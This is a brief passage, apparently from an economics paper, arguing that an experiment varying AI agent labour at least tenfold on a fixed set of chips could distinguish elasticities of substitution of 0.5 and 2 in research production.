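Twofold changes would probably be too small to distinguish between these elasticities, however. Doubling labour alone multiplies research input by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy experiment and harder in a survey. Ten times the labour multiplies research input by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively. An experiment that varied AI labour at least tenfold on a fixed set of chips could therefore tell the two elasticities apart, and companies that run thousands of agents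 could already attempt one.
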